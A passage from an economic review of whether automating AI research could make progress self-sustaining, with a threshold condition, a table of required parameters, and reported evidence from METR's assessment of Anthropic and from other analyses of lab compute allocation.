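Jaffe and Sherburn add improving taste as a further source of research effort. A doubling every 4.6 points increases the value of each unit of experimental compute by ln 2/4.6 = 0.151 per point. The condition for a self-sustaining loop becomes

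γ · (share spent on AI researchers) + 0.151 · (share spent on experiments) > 0.154

The shares are of total research spending, and money spent on human researchers adds nothing to the left side. The parameter γ is the proportional increase, for each additional ECI point, in the research work that a unit of inference compute does. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. The next table shows the γ that the condition requires for the central estimate of the trend and for the slow end of its interval.

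| Spending on humans / experiments / AI researchers | γ needed, doubling every 4.6 points | γ needed, doubling every 8.8 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% / 50% / 50% | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0% / 90% / 10% | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| 33% / 20% / 47% | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 33% / 40% / 27% | 0.35 | 0.46 |

With full automation and the central estimate, most of the plausible range for γ is high enough for the loop to sustain itself. If a third of the spending still goes to people, only the upper half of the range is high enough, and none of it is once experiments take more than about 30%. Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that γ doesn't already include the benefit of better taste. If it does, they have counted that benefit twice.

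Much of this depends on full automation, which may arrive unevenly, partly because some ideas take more resources to test than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making inference more efficient, and least where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Progress could therefore speed up only temporarily. Suppose two processes each account for half of a system's computing cost, and AI can improve only the one that is easy to test. Even if AI cut the cost of that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double.

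### What laboratories report

Reports from inside the companies mostly concern overall speed. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks working at the company. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figure as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

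METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

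A bottleneck on experiments could still exist, since Anthropic's chips were not fixed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling labor alone then makes progress 1.46 times as fast, and doubling both labor and compute makes it twice as fast. He attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI once he includes the growth in research compute.

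Tadepalli argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on this exact formula. But any formula of this kind is built on the assumption that experiments matter, so the calculation can't also be evidence that they do. Under this formula, the pace of research also has no upper limit, and a lab with fixed research compute could still double its pace with 3.5 times the labor.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also published curves showing how their models' loss after pre-training has fallen over time. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI's, as part of a discussion about using loss to limit the pace of development. The fall in loss is another measure of overall speed, but it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning after pre-training. It also doesn't show how many experiments it took to find the improvements that lowered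 the loss.

Some direct evidence suggests that labs are changing how they divide their compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, so it could now be anything from a small fraction to nearly all. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly report how they allocate compute. Such figures from several companies would give a much better basis for estimates like Whitfill and Wu's.

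A more direct test would be to give teams inside a lab randomly chosen amounts of labor and experimental compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. Using AI labor instead of human labor would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers in a survey how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
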